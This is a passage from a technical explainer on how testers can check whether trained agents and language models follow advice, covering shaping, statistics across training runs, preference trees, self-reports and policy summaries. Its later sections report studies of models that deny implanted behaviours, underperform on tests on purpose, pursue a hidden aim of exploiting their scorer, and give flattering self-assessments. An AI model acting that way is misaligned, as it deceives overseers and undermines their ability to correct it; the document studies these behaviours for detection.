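The shift depends on the state but is the same for every action in it. Suppose a passenger is waiting, the taxi has 5 units of fuel, and the task reward makes picking up now worth 0.93 and refuelling first worth 0.90. If the advice gives that state a score Φ of 0.4, both values fall by 0.4, to 0.53 and 0.50. Picking up now is still better by 0.03, as it would be with any other score.

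If only one policy is optimal and both taxis train until they reach it, the advised and unadvised taxis end up identical, and either both keep the fuel rule or both break it. A tester who compares the finished policies would correctly attribute neither result to the advice, because the unadvised taxi does the same thing. To find out whether the advice changed the speed of learning, the tester has to compare the learning curves, for example by counting how many steps each taxi needs before it follows the rule in 90% of trigger cases.

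Real training stops before the optimum, so advice of this kind can make a large difference. The clearest evidence comes from Kadkol and Wong, whose agents learn from a program written by a language model. In one version of their method, they estimated how promising each situation was if the program chose the actions, and gave every action in that situation the same starting value. Like a potential, this favours no action over another. In a task that requires fetching a key, opening a door and picking up a box, most agents with one faulty skill in their advice reached a return of about 0.9 within half a million steps, while an agent without help stayed near zero throughout. The starting values don't explain all of this difference, because the agents also tried the program's actions while exploring.

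The effect of advice can also change during training. When Kadkol and Wong trained agents to copy the same faulty programs' actions, the agents' returns mostly began high, fell almost to zero between half a million and one million steps, and then recovered, to between 0.4 and 0.7 for programs with a single faulty skill. Further training overwrote the copied behaviour before the agents learned anything to replace it. So the tester should choose the stopping point before seeing any results, and preferably report conformance throughout training.

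The effect of advice quality on return also depends on the difficulty of the task. On two easy tasks, agents with bad, good and excellent advice reached similar returns within a million steps. On the task with the box, agents with bad advice levelled off at a return of about 0.1 while the others kept improving. Kadkol and Wong did not measure conformance to the advice, so agents with equal returns may still have behaved differently.

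### Taking the feedback away at run time

A policy that reads the advice while it acts may behave well only when it has the text. To find out whether training put the advice into the weights, a tester can run the policy without the text. This test is only meaningful if the tester compares the result with that of a policy trained without the advice, because practice at the task also improves a policy.

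Song and colleagues did both for a model that received critiques of its answers during training. The table shows the share of puzzles each model solved on the first attempt, without a critique.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Reward only | 0.373 | 0.125 |
| Reward, with critiques in the prompt for a second attempt | 0.352 | 0.950 |
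| Also trained to give the revised answer straight away | 0.802 | 0.976 |
| Also trained to predict the critique | 0.880 | 0.978 |

On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle, including critiques in the prompt during training did not improve the model's first attempt. That attempt improved only when the training objective taught the model to apply the content of the critiques in it. On Binary Matrix, however, critiques in the prompt were almost enough by themselves. A tester therefore can't tell from the training method whether a model has absorbed the advice, and has to run it without the critiques.

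To check whether the detail in the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. The model trained to give its revised answer straight away did worse with these sentences than with full critiques, so the whole gain can't come from having a second attempt and being told whether the first was correct.

Later results are similar, but with smaller gains. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used verbal feedback to train a model to imitate how people talk and make decisions. Without feedback at run time, it averaged 0.726 over ten tasks. A model trained on the same data with numerical rewards averaged 0.678, and the original model averaged 0.533. The feedback-trained model did worse than the reward-trained one on two of the tasks. It had also practised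 on revised replies, which the reward-trained model never produced, so the two models differed in amount of practice as well as in feedback.

In simulated negotiations studied by Sun and colleagues, the written feedback covered several aspects of behaviour separately, including whether the model kept its secrets, while the numerical reward merged them into one score. Secret-keeping got worse during training with the numerical reward and held up better with written feedback. This result is more useful for attribution than the average because it compares a specific behaviour that the feedback mentions, which is much closer to testing a piece of advice than comparing overall scores is.

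The critiques in these studies usually come from another model, so the trained model may just be learning that model's skills. Sun and colleagues' model received most of its feedback from GPT-5-nano but beat it on nine of the ten tasks, which would be hard to explain by imitation alone.

Sometimes a tester can't cleanly remove the advice from the prompt. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model to produce answers that match whatever feedback appears in its prompt. It solved 68.5% of a set of maths problems when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. This shows that the text controls the model's answers at run time, not that the model has absorbed the feedback. Luo and colleagues left running the model without feedback text to future work. A model that has always seen feedback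 in its prompt may behave oddly without it because the prompt looks unfamiliar. Including some training examples with an empty feedback slot would avoid this.

Tayal and colleagues describe a related choice about whether to include the critique in the training data. Early methods trained only on the improved answer, while later ones included the critique so that the model could learn how a critique leads to a correction. A model trained the second way may learn to follow any critique, even a wrong one. Giving it opposite advice at run time would expose that fault, but removing the advice would not.

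A fuller design varies separately whether the advice is present in training and at run time. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares teams of agents, some of which learned language in training, both when they exchanged no messages and when they received perfect ones. Learning language improved performance in both cases, so better messages can't explain all of the benefit. For a taxi that reads its advice, the equivalent would be four tests, in which taxis trained with the advice and taxis trained without it are each run with and without the sentence in their input.

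### Why training runs are the unit

Suppose the owner trains five taxis with the fuel rule and five without, each from a different seed, and measures how often each conforms on 1,000 independent trigger cases.

| | Conformance in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Advised | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Unadvised | 0.91, 0.94, 0.90, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.92 |

The difference is 0.02. Within each group, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.0158, so the standard error of the difference is

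√(0.0158²/5 + 0.0158²/5) ≈ 0.010.

Ten runs in two groups give eight degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.306. The interval is therefore 0.02 ± 0.023, or about −0.003 to 0.043. It includes zero, so the experiment hasn't shown that the difference is due to the advice.

The independent samples are the five training runs in each group, because chance differences in training affect all 1,000 of a run's cases together. Pooling the 5,000 cases in each group and treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 0.005 and an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.03, which excludes zero, but that interval describes only these ten taxis. The owner wants to know what the advice does to a taxi in general, and has tried it five times. More cases would measure each taxi more precisely but wouldn't show how the next one would turn out. Here, even an unlimited number of cases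 would reduce the correct standard error only from 0.010 to about 0.009.

If the true difference is 0.02 and the spread stays the same, the owner would need about 11 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same seeds in both groups helps only if runs with the same seed tend to do well or badly together. If the runs above were paired in the order listed, the interval would widen to about −0.016 to 0.056.

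The result makes a large effect unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the advice did nothing. If the owner had decided beforehand that only a gain of at least 0.05 was worth having, the interval would show that the advice probably didn't produce one.

The unadvised taxis also left little room for improvement, because they already conformed 92% of the time. The test would be more informative on layouts where the quickest route avoids the pump and an unadvised taxi often runs low. The owner should choose those layouts using a separate set of unadvised taxis. Otherwise, the selection will include some layouts where the comparison taxis ran low only by chance, and the advice will look better than it is.

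Chance can be ruled out as the explanation for some published gaps but not others. Li and colleagues report averages of 46.3% and 39.6% over five runs per method, with standard deviations of 0.65 and 0.68 points, so chance can't explain that gap. In one version of their game, Zhang and colleagues' agent won 79% of the time and its best rival 63%, also over five runs, with spreads of 15 and 18 points. If those spreads are standard deviations, the interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 40 points, and the 16-point gap could be luck.

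### When retraining costs too much

Ten runs are feasible for a small agent. Gu and colleagues needed about 40 hours on one graphics card to train an agent, so ten runs would take about 400 hours. Training a leading language model ten times to test one piece of advice is not feasible, so developers have to use a method that needs less computation.

The easiest option is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A developer can test the copies from just before and just after the advice entered training. But the later copy has also had more of the other training, so if conformance rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the comparison can't show how much of the rise the advice caused.

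Branching from an earlier checkpoint avoids most of the computation that complete retraining requires. The developer continues training from that checkpoint twice, once with the advice and once with the same amount of irrelevant advice, and then repeats both runs with new seeds. Updating only a small set of added weights reduces the computation further. Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way for about 100 steps. Because all the branches share one starting model, they probably vary less than complete retraining runs would, and the result applies to that starting model.

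Another option is to fine-tune smaller models from the same family. Li and colleagues found similar gains over the plain reward in a 7-billion-parameter model (6.7 points) and a different 4-billion-parameter model (7.1 points), which is mildly reassuring. But both are small, and a larger model may understand advice that a small one can't use, or may already behave as advised. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would at least show whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size.

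When the advice is a long list of rules, the developer can randomise which rules go into training instead of which runs receive the advice. With 40 rules, the developer trains one model on a random 20, then compares its conformance to those 20 with its conformance to the other 20, counting each rule as one observation. This needs no second model, but learning one rule can change conformance to another. A model that learns 20 rules about careful driving may infer several of the missing ones, and the comparison will then understate the effect of the advice.

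## Having the agent report which advice it kept

Comparing policies takes several training runs for each piece of advice. Having the agent report which advice it kept would take much less computation, if the report were reliable. In 2022, Verma and colleagues made such a report a formal requirement, called advice-conformance verification. The agent must show the adviser how far it used the advice and, if possible, which parts it rejected for the sake of the task.

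Verma and colleagues use a diagram called a preference tree because a small network can't report in words, whereas a language model can answer questions. In both cases, the report may not match what the policy does.

### How a preference tree works

The method samples states from the environment and shows the adviser images of them in pairs. The adviser picks one state from each pair, and the method pairs the chosen states again in further rounds until one is left. The first-round pairs are close to random, so that nobody can rig the result by arranging them.

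Suppose the taxi owner judges four states, all with a passenger aboard. The taxi has 8 units of fuel in state A, 3 in B, 5 in C and 1 in D. The owner always prefers more fuel, so A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C in the final.

The tournament bracket contains A three times, because A appears again after each win. The preference tree keeps one copy of each state, with the states it beat directly beneath it, so B and C go under A, and D goes under C. Each link's weight is the difference between the heights its two states reached in the bracket. A won twice, C won once, and B and D never won, so the weights are 2 from A to B, 1 from A to C, and 1 from C to D.

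The next step gives each state a value. A state that beat nobody gets −r_b, where r_b is a positive constant. Any other state s gets an average over the n states directly beneath it:

v(s) = (1/n) Σ [v(c) + r_e · w(s, c)],

where c is a state beneath s, w(s, c) is the weight of the link and r_e is another positive constant. With both constants set to 1, B and D are worth −1. C is worth −1 + 1 = 0. For A, the link to B contributes −1 + 2 = 1 and the link to C contributes 0 + 1 = 1, so A is worth 1.

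These values depend on the draw. If A had met C in the first round and B had met D, the state with 3 units would have been worth 0 and the state with 5 units would have been worth −1, although the owner prefers 5. This happens in one of the three possible draws. More rounds of comparison would correct the error, but a knockout tournament doesn't include them.

The agent also needs a reward for states outside the tree. The published formula multiplies each tree state's value by its depth and by its similarity to the new state, then takes the smallest product. Taken literally, the formula could penalise a state almost identical to A, because even a slight resemblance to D gives a negative product. It was probably meant to use the most similar state.

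The agent then trains on a shaped reward, R(s, a) + z(s)F(s), where R is the task reward, F is the reward from the tree, and z is a weight the agent learns for each state. Unlike potential-based shaping, this can change which policy is best, so the learned weight has to protect the agent from bad advice.

Finally, the method reruns the tournament with the same first-round pairs, but now the state with the higher shaped reward wins. Suppose the task reward is 0.2 in A, 0.5 in C, 0.8 in B and 0.9 in D. States with less fuel have higher task rewards because the taxi has usually driven further towards the destination. The table uses the tree values as F and the same weight in every state.

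| State | Fuel | Value from the owner's tree | Shaped reward if z = 1 | Shaped reward if z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

With a weight of 1, the same states win, so the trees match. But with a weight of 0.1, B beats A, D beats C, and D wins the final. If the top of the tree shows a taxi on its last unit of fuel, the owner can tell that the task reward has outweighed the advice.

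### What the tree leaves out

Verma and colleagues tried the method on two cases, both with their walking humanoid. In the first, the advice was the task reward itself. The learned weight was roughly constant across states, and the trees matched. This is weak evidence for the method, because adding a constant positive multiple of the task reward to itself can't change the order of the states.

In the second case, the advice was to stand straight, but the agent's tree favoured bent postures. This revealed a conflict that could not be seen from the near-optimal return.

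However, the agent's tree comes from its shaped reward, not its actions, and Verma and colleagues didn't measure how straight the humanoid stood while it walked. This matters more for the taxi if its only task reward is 1 for the second completed job. The task reward is then zero in all four states of the example, so any positive weight on the advice, even one-thousandth, reproduces the owner's tree, and even a taxi that drove at random would pass the check.

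The opposite error can also occur, where the policy follows advice that the agent's tree contradicts. A shaped reward ranks states one at a time, whereas a policy takes later rewards into account. The tree could rank 3 units of fuel above 8, and the taxi could still refuel early because running out would end the run and lose both jobs.

Verma and colleagues also showed the two trees from the standing case to 20 people. All 20 saw that the trees expressed different preferences. The researchers then told them that the first tree favoured a straight posture and asked whether the second favoured a bent one, and 85% agreed. This suggests that people can read the trees, but the test was easy. The answer to the second part was included in the question, and a participant who called every pair of trees different would have passed the first part. The study also does not show that the agent's tree accurately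 described its behaviour, since people can read an inaccurate tree just as easily.

The advice was given as choices between images, which are a poor substitute for a sentence. The 4-unit rule permits both 8 units of fuel and 5, but a tournament forces the owner to prefer one of them. The resulting tree could just as well mean "more fuel is always better", and it cannot represent exceptions.

A behavioural version would let the trained policy decide each match. The tester would repeatedly start the taxi where it could reach either of two states with similar effort and task reward, and the state it chose more often would win. If one state were closer, the taxi might choose it for that reason alone. The tester should also run the tournament with an unadvised taxi, because its tree may agree with the owner's too. Verma and colleagues planned to try other domains, kinds of advice and learning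 algorithms, but there seems to be no published follow-up that tests preference trees further.

### Rewards that people can read

A related method, from *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022), makes the whole reward function readable by representing it as a decision tree. Each branch compares one quantity with a threshold, and each leaf gives a reward per time step. For the taxi, the first branch could test whether a passenger is aboard and the second whether the fuel is at least 4.

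The adviser compares whole runs instead of single states. From these comparisons, the algorithm estimates how good each run was and spreads that estimate evenly over the run's time steps. Each leaf of the tree gets the average of the estimates for the steps that fall in it. The algorithm splits leaves where this improves the fit, then prunes the tree to keep it small.

Suppose the owner's comparisons give a good ride a value of 1 and a bad ride a value of −1, and both last 10 steps. The bad ride spends 2 steps carrying a passenger on low fuel. The low-fuel leaf then gets −0.1 per step, and a single leaf for everything else gets (1 − 0.8)/18, or about 0.01. The bad ride's eight harmless steps lower the second leaf's value because the algorithm has no information about which steps the owner disliked.

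A tree of this kind covers every state and shows the threshold it has learned, so the owner can notice if the threshold is 6 instead of 4. The agent also trains on exactly the reward the owner reads. Reading the tree is therefore a good way to check whether the advice entered training correctly, but the owner still has to test what the policy learned from it.

### Asking a language model

A language model can sometimes describe a habit that was never described during its training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of behaviour such as taking risks, and the models could then describe their own inclination to take risks. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could report something more exact.

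The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Every character had five weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They gave the models 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights those choices implied. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

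The implied weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. The reported weights correlated with the implied ones at 0.54 and 0.50. When the original models answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so the reports are too imprecise to confirm a 4-unit threshold.

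The random weights matter because sensible advice is easy to guess. A model controlling the taxi might claim to refuel early simply because most drivers do. A tester could make guessing harder by choosing an arbitrary threshold, such as 7 units, but a model that had read the rule might recite it without acting on it.

The regression could also provide the behavioural check that preference trees lack. A tester would vary the fuel, the distance to the pump and the cost of a detour, record when the taxi refuels, and estimate how much each factor affects its choice. The owner could then compare those estimates with the taxi's report.

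### Learning the behaviour without being able to report it

A poor report doesn't show that training failed. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models and tested them at different points in training. After 1,000 steps, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report. A tester who relied on the model's report at step 1,000 would have badly underestimated what it had learned.

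Smaller models from the same family eventually made choices about as well as the largest one, but the accuracy of their reports didn't recover. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the final correlation between reports and choices was negative, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. When the largest model could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, but the researchers tried this in only one run.

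One possible reason is where the network stores what it learns. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports were markedly more accurate than when they also trained later layers. Perhaps the parts of the network that produce descriptions can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

Training can reduce a model's ability to report a rule it follows. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from corrected recipes and another from a reward for leaving the ingredients out. When asked what they would cook with, the trained versions avoided all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes, compared with 4% for the original model. But when asked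 to list what they would avoid, they named an average of 0.16 and 0.07 of the five, compared with 0.48 for the original.

The models had probably learned to avoid the words as well as the ingredients. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the share of answers that included at least one of the five forbidden ingredients fell from 93% to 36% after training on corrected recipes and to 14% after training with the reward. The models applied the rule too broadly, since it didn't cover chefs, and their avoidance of the words makes asking them to name the forbidden ingredients a poor test. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the recipe training left the score at 0.16 and reduced compliance from 90% to 78%.

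Asking the model to list the ingredients it would personally use worked better. Its answers correctly predicted 87.8% of the time whether each of the five ingredients would be missing from its recipe, compared with 77.4% for a predictor that knew only how often the model left out each one. So for advice that forbids something, it may be better to ask the model what it would do in a particular case than to ask it to list its rules. However, Agarwal tested only one small model on one kind of task.

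### Plausible reports that fit any model

The more worrying error is a report that sounds convincing but doesn't describe the model that gave it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved on nine tests, including tests of flattery, cheating and lying under pressure. They asked each model to predict how often it would show a given behavior under different conditions, and compared these predictions with several alternatives.

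| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
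| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was therefore no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The answers were also flattering, since on tests where a high rate was harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) than a generic agent's. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in the frontier models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, but their results don't rule out a small one.

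These results are compatible with Plunkett and colleagues' more encouraging ones. The hidden weights in their experiment were narrow, arbitrary and recently learned, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about broad habits that many models share. Ordinary advice probably falls between the two. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the internal representations behind such self-descriptions are specific to a domain, so a model that accurately reports its attitude to risk may still misreport how polite it is.

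A model's answers about itself can be a poor guide to its behaviour even when the questionnaire was designed for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 questions, 30 times each, about habits such as needless refusals, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the models' answers and the human ratings was 0.09, though it was 0.40 for verbosity. For responsiveness, the answers agreed better with other language models' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18), so a tester shouldn't rely on a language model alone to confirm another model's report.

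Reports can also improve faster than behaviour, even when the two are correlated. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79.

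After retraining, the trivia models' self-ratings improved more than their behavior did. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average measured harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71, then fell only to 0.43 after retraining. Their self-ratings rose from near 0.04 to 0.62, then fell to 0.14. Retraining thus reversed about 44% of the rise in measured harm but more than 80% of the rise in self-rated harm. The largest model recovered well, so most of the gap came from the two smaller ones. An adviser who corrects a model and then asks it whether it has improved could easily be told yes while much of the harmful behavior remains.

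### Training a model to report

Practice makes reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reports and choices rose to about 0.75. It also rose for new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

Training a model to describe itself can change the behaviour it describes. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that kind of behaviour, but their behaviour also shifted, so part of what they had learned described how they behaved before the training.

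An introspection adapter avoids this problem, because it is a small set of added weights that a tester attaches only when asking questions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks, into each of hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They then trained one adapter to make all the copies describe their own behaviours. A tester can attach this adapter to a new copy whose behaviour is unknown.

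The adapter was tested on 56 models that other researchers had trained to have one of 14 worrying behaviours and to deny it when questioned. An automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, though it had ten guesses per model. The adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter did less well on a model with many related habits, all of which served a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2 without it, but never described the aim behind them. So a model trained on advice might accurately report several things it does without revealing the rule that connects them.

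False alarms are the main weakness. Two of the models deliberately underperformed on tests. With the adapter attached, they claimed some behaviour of this kind in 33.0% of their answers, but similar models that didn't underperform did so in 15.8% of theirs. One such claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose. If one model in ten does this, a claim raises the probability from 10% to roughly 19%.

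Reporting side effects is harder, because nobody has chosen the behaviour in advance. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 models that people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and shared online. They measured whether each had become safer, riskier or neither on 13 kinds of harmful request. Without special training, versions of a 14-billion-parameter model described the change correctly 12.9% of the time, in a test where always giving the most common answer would score 64.6%. A specially designed adapter raised accuracy to 72.6% on models it hadn't seen.

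A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity scored 66.4% on the same test, and it was better than the adapter at recognising the less common answers. When both the models and the kinds of request were new, the adapter scored 56.3% and the classifier 45.0%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.4%. So the adapter is modestly more accurate, by a margin that varies with the test, and it can also explain the change in a sentence.

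### Testing the report itself

Even an accurate report may come from clues in the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which a model sees texts labelled according to its own internal activity and then predicts the labels of new texts. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the model. When the researchers created labels unrelated to the texts' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to little better than always giving the most common label. So its earlier success may not have involved any access to its internal states.

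*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also recommends rewording the question to see whether the answer stays the same, and comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. If the model attributes its behaviour to an internal feature, removing that feature should change the behaviour.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a shared cause of the models' choices and reports. They measured which trained weights mattered for making a choice and which mattered for reporting the preference, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical in direction, the average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. The groups overlap too much for a low score to be strong evidence that a particular model's reports are inaccurate, but the measurement doesn't require anyone to understand its reports.

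For the taxi, an owner could train several copies of a language model, advising them to refuel at different thresholds between 2 and 8 units. The owner would then work out from each copy's driving when it refuels, and ask it what threshold it uses. The useful copies are those that departed from the advice. If one was told to refuel at 7 units but waits until 4 because stopping earlier would lose a job, an accurate report would give 4. An answer of 7 would repeat the advice instead of describing the copy's behaviour.

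Even a perfectly accurate report of this kind wouldn't show that the advice caused the behaviour. The model has no record of whether the taxi would have refuelled at 4 units without the advice, because that training run never happened. The owner can still ask the same question of a comparison policy trained without the advice. If it gives the same answer, the first taxi's report is no evidence that the advice had any effect.

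## Summarising the policy's behaviour

An owner who doesn't trust the taxi's report can watch it drive, but watching 10,000 runs at 20 seconds each would take more than 55 hours. Most runs would also be dull. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A policy summary is a short set of clips, cases or sentences meant to convey how a policy behaves overall. The person who gave the advice can use it to look for signs that the policy follows the advice, without watching every run. *HIGHLIGHTS* compares a good summary to the videos scouting agencies make of athletes, except that the summary should also include failures.

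A few clips can't establish a conformance rate. If a taxi breaks the fuel rule on one in five relevant rides, a random sample of five such rides will contain no violations about a third of the time. Summaries are more useful for finding violations and getting a sense of what the taxi has learned than for measuring how often it conforms.

### Clips of the most important moments

Amir and Amir's algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, picks the moments when most is at stake. It uses the agent's own estimates of the action values Q(s, a). The importance of a state is

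I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions available there. A large gap means that one wrong move would cost a lot.

The algorithm runs the agent and scores each state as it comes up. It adds states to the summary until the summary is full. After that, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring state in the summary only if it scores higher. The summary shows each state in a clip that includes the moments before and after it. For Amir and Amir's Pac-Man agents, a summary held five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 games, with a minimum interval between clips to prevent overlap. People who watched these summaries were better at choosing the stronger agent than people who watched random clips or the first few clips of play.

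The taxi's grid could also include a cliff, with a large penalty for driving over it. At the edge, staying on the road is worth 9 and driving over is worth −10, so the state scores 19. In another state, a passenger is waiting and the taxi has 5 units of fuel, which is enough for the ride but not enough to keep the rule. Picking up now is worth 9.1, refuelling first is worth 8.9, and the other actions fall in between, so the state scores 0.2. If the 50 runs supply at least five separate clips of the cliff edge, the summary will contain only those clips and won't show the owner how the policy handles fuel.

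The refuelling choice scores low because it hardly affects the task reward, but people often give advice about a choice for that same reason. The scores also depend on what the agent has learned. If the taxi never learned that running low can strand a passenger, its values for a safe choice and a risky one differ little, and the summary may leave out the riskiest moments. A potential-based shaping reward wouldn't help, because it leaves the difference between the action values unchanged.

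A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is designed to avoid five clips of the same thing. It compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that one if the new state scores higher, so cliff-edge states mainly replace each other. The variant improved people's judgements of the Pac-Man agents further. For the fuel rule, though, the result would depend on the order in which the taxi encountered states. A refuelling clip added while there are free places can stay, but if cliff clips have already taken all five, it needs a score above 19 to get in.

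Later researchers sometimes use the gap between the best and second-best actions instead. This suits games with redundant controls, where actions the agent never uses can have very low values and inflate the original score. At the cliff edge, turning back might be almost as good as driving on, so the score could drop from 19 to well under 1. The refuelling choice would then be more likely to appear in the summary, but still not certain to.

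A tester who already knows the advice can use it to choose clips. The tester collects the trigger cases, shows a random sample of them, and adds the cases with the least fuel while a passenger was aboard. Labelling these two groups separately is best, since the worst cases help find violations but misrepresent ordinary driving.

### Clips from which a reader can predict the rest

Another approach simulates a reader who generalises from examples in a particular way, then chooses the examples from which that reader can best reconstruct the whole policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tried two kinds of simulated reader. An imitating reader expects the agent to do what it did in similar examples. A goal-inferring reader works out what reward the agent seems to be pursuing and expects it to keep pursuing that reward.

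Suppose a clip shows the taxi refuelling at 5 units of fuel while a passenger waits. A reader who predicts by imitation expects the taxi to refuel again at 5 units, and perhaps at 4 or 6. A reader who infers goals might conclude that the policy aims to keep the tank full, and expect the taxi to refuel even at 8 units. The first reader needs examples above and below the fuel level that triggers refuelling, while the second may learn more from a few complete rides in which refuelling causes a delay.

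Choosing examples for the wrong kind of reader can make the reconstruction much less accurate. With one pair of grid-world summaries, two simulated readers correctly predicted 63% and 91% of the agent's unseen actions when each had the summary made for it, but only 20% and 24% when the summaries were swapped. Lage and colleagues chose this pair for a study with people because it showed the pattern clearly, so the usual loss may be smaller. In a small Pac-Man game, the goal-inferring reader did about as well with either summary.

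They then showed 147 people one summary each and asked them to predict nine further actions. On a simulated HIV treatment task with the medical names disguised, 78% of participants described imitating the examples, and only one described inferring goals. People whose summary suited imitation got 45% of the predictions right, compared with 33% for the others and 25% for guessing. In the grid world, the choice of summary made no difference (the averages were 38% and 37%). Participants there used a mixture of methods, and some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the colours of the tiles.

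Even with the better HIV summary, people got more than half of their predictions wrong. An owner who feels sure how the taxi will behave after watching some clips may be just as mistaken. A simple check is to leave some trigger cases out of the summary, ask the owner what the taxi will do in each, and compare the answers with what it does. If the owner can't predict these cases, the summary hasn't conveyed how the taxi treats the fuel rule.

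### Clips of two policies disagreeing

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare an advised taxi with an unadvised one. Both taxis will rate the cliff as important and steer away from it, so their HIGHLIGHTS summaries may look the same even if only one follows the fuel rule. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) instead look for states where two policies choose different actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 13 works that summarise a policy through sequences of its behaviour, but only two that compare policies.

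One policy, the leader, acts in the environment, and at each state the algorithm also computes the action the other policy would take. When the two actions differ, the other policy takes over for a fixed number of steps while the algorithm records its path. The algorithm then returns to the point of disagreement and lets the leader continue. A clip shows both paths at once. Because the leader determines which states are visited, the procedure runs again with the roles swapped.

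There are usually far too many disagreements to show, so the algorithm ranks them by

importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the states in which the two paths end. V adds together both policies' ratings of a state, after rescaling each policy's values to run from 0 to 1. Two cars that overtake on different sides and end up in equally good positions therefore score close to zero.

Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. Those who watched disagreement clips did significantly better on all three pairs of agents than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. The HIGHLIGHTS viewers were apparently put off the best agent by one clip in which it looked indecisive as it hopped between logs, though its average score was about double that of either of the other two.

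In a second experiment, 45 people judged which of two drivers had more of a particular trait, a task closer to judging whether a policy follows advice. Disagreement clips gave a significant advantage for only one of the two pairs of drivers. Much of that advantage was due to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver all showed it in the bottom lane.

For the fuel rule, the two policies would be an advised taxi and its comparison policy. With the advised taxi leading, a typical clip would show it heading for the pump, whereas the other taxi would pick up the passenger. Letting the unadvised taxi lead may be more informative, because an advised taxi that refuels early seldom gets down to its last few units of fuel. The unadvised taxi will reach those states, and the clips then show whether the advised taxi would recover from them.

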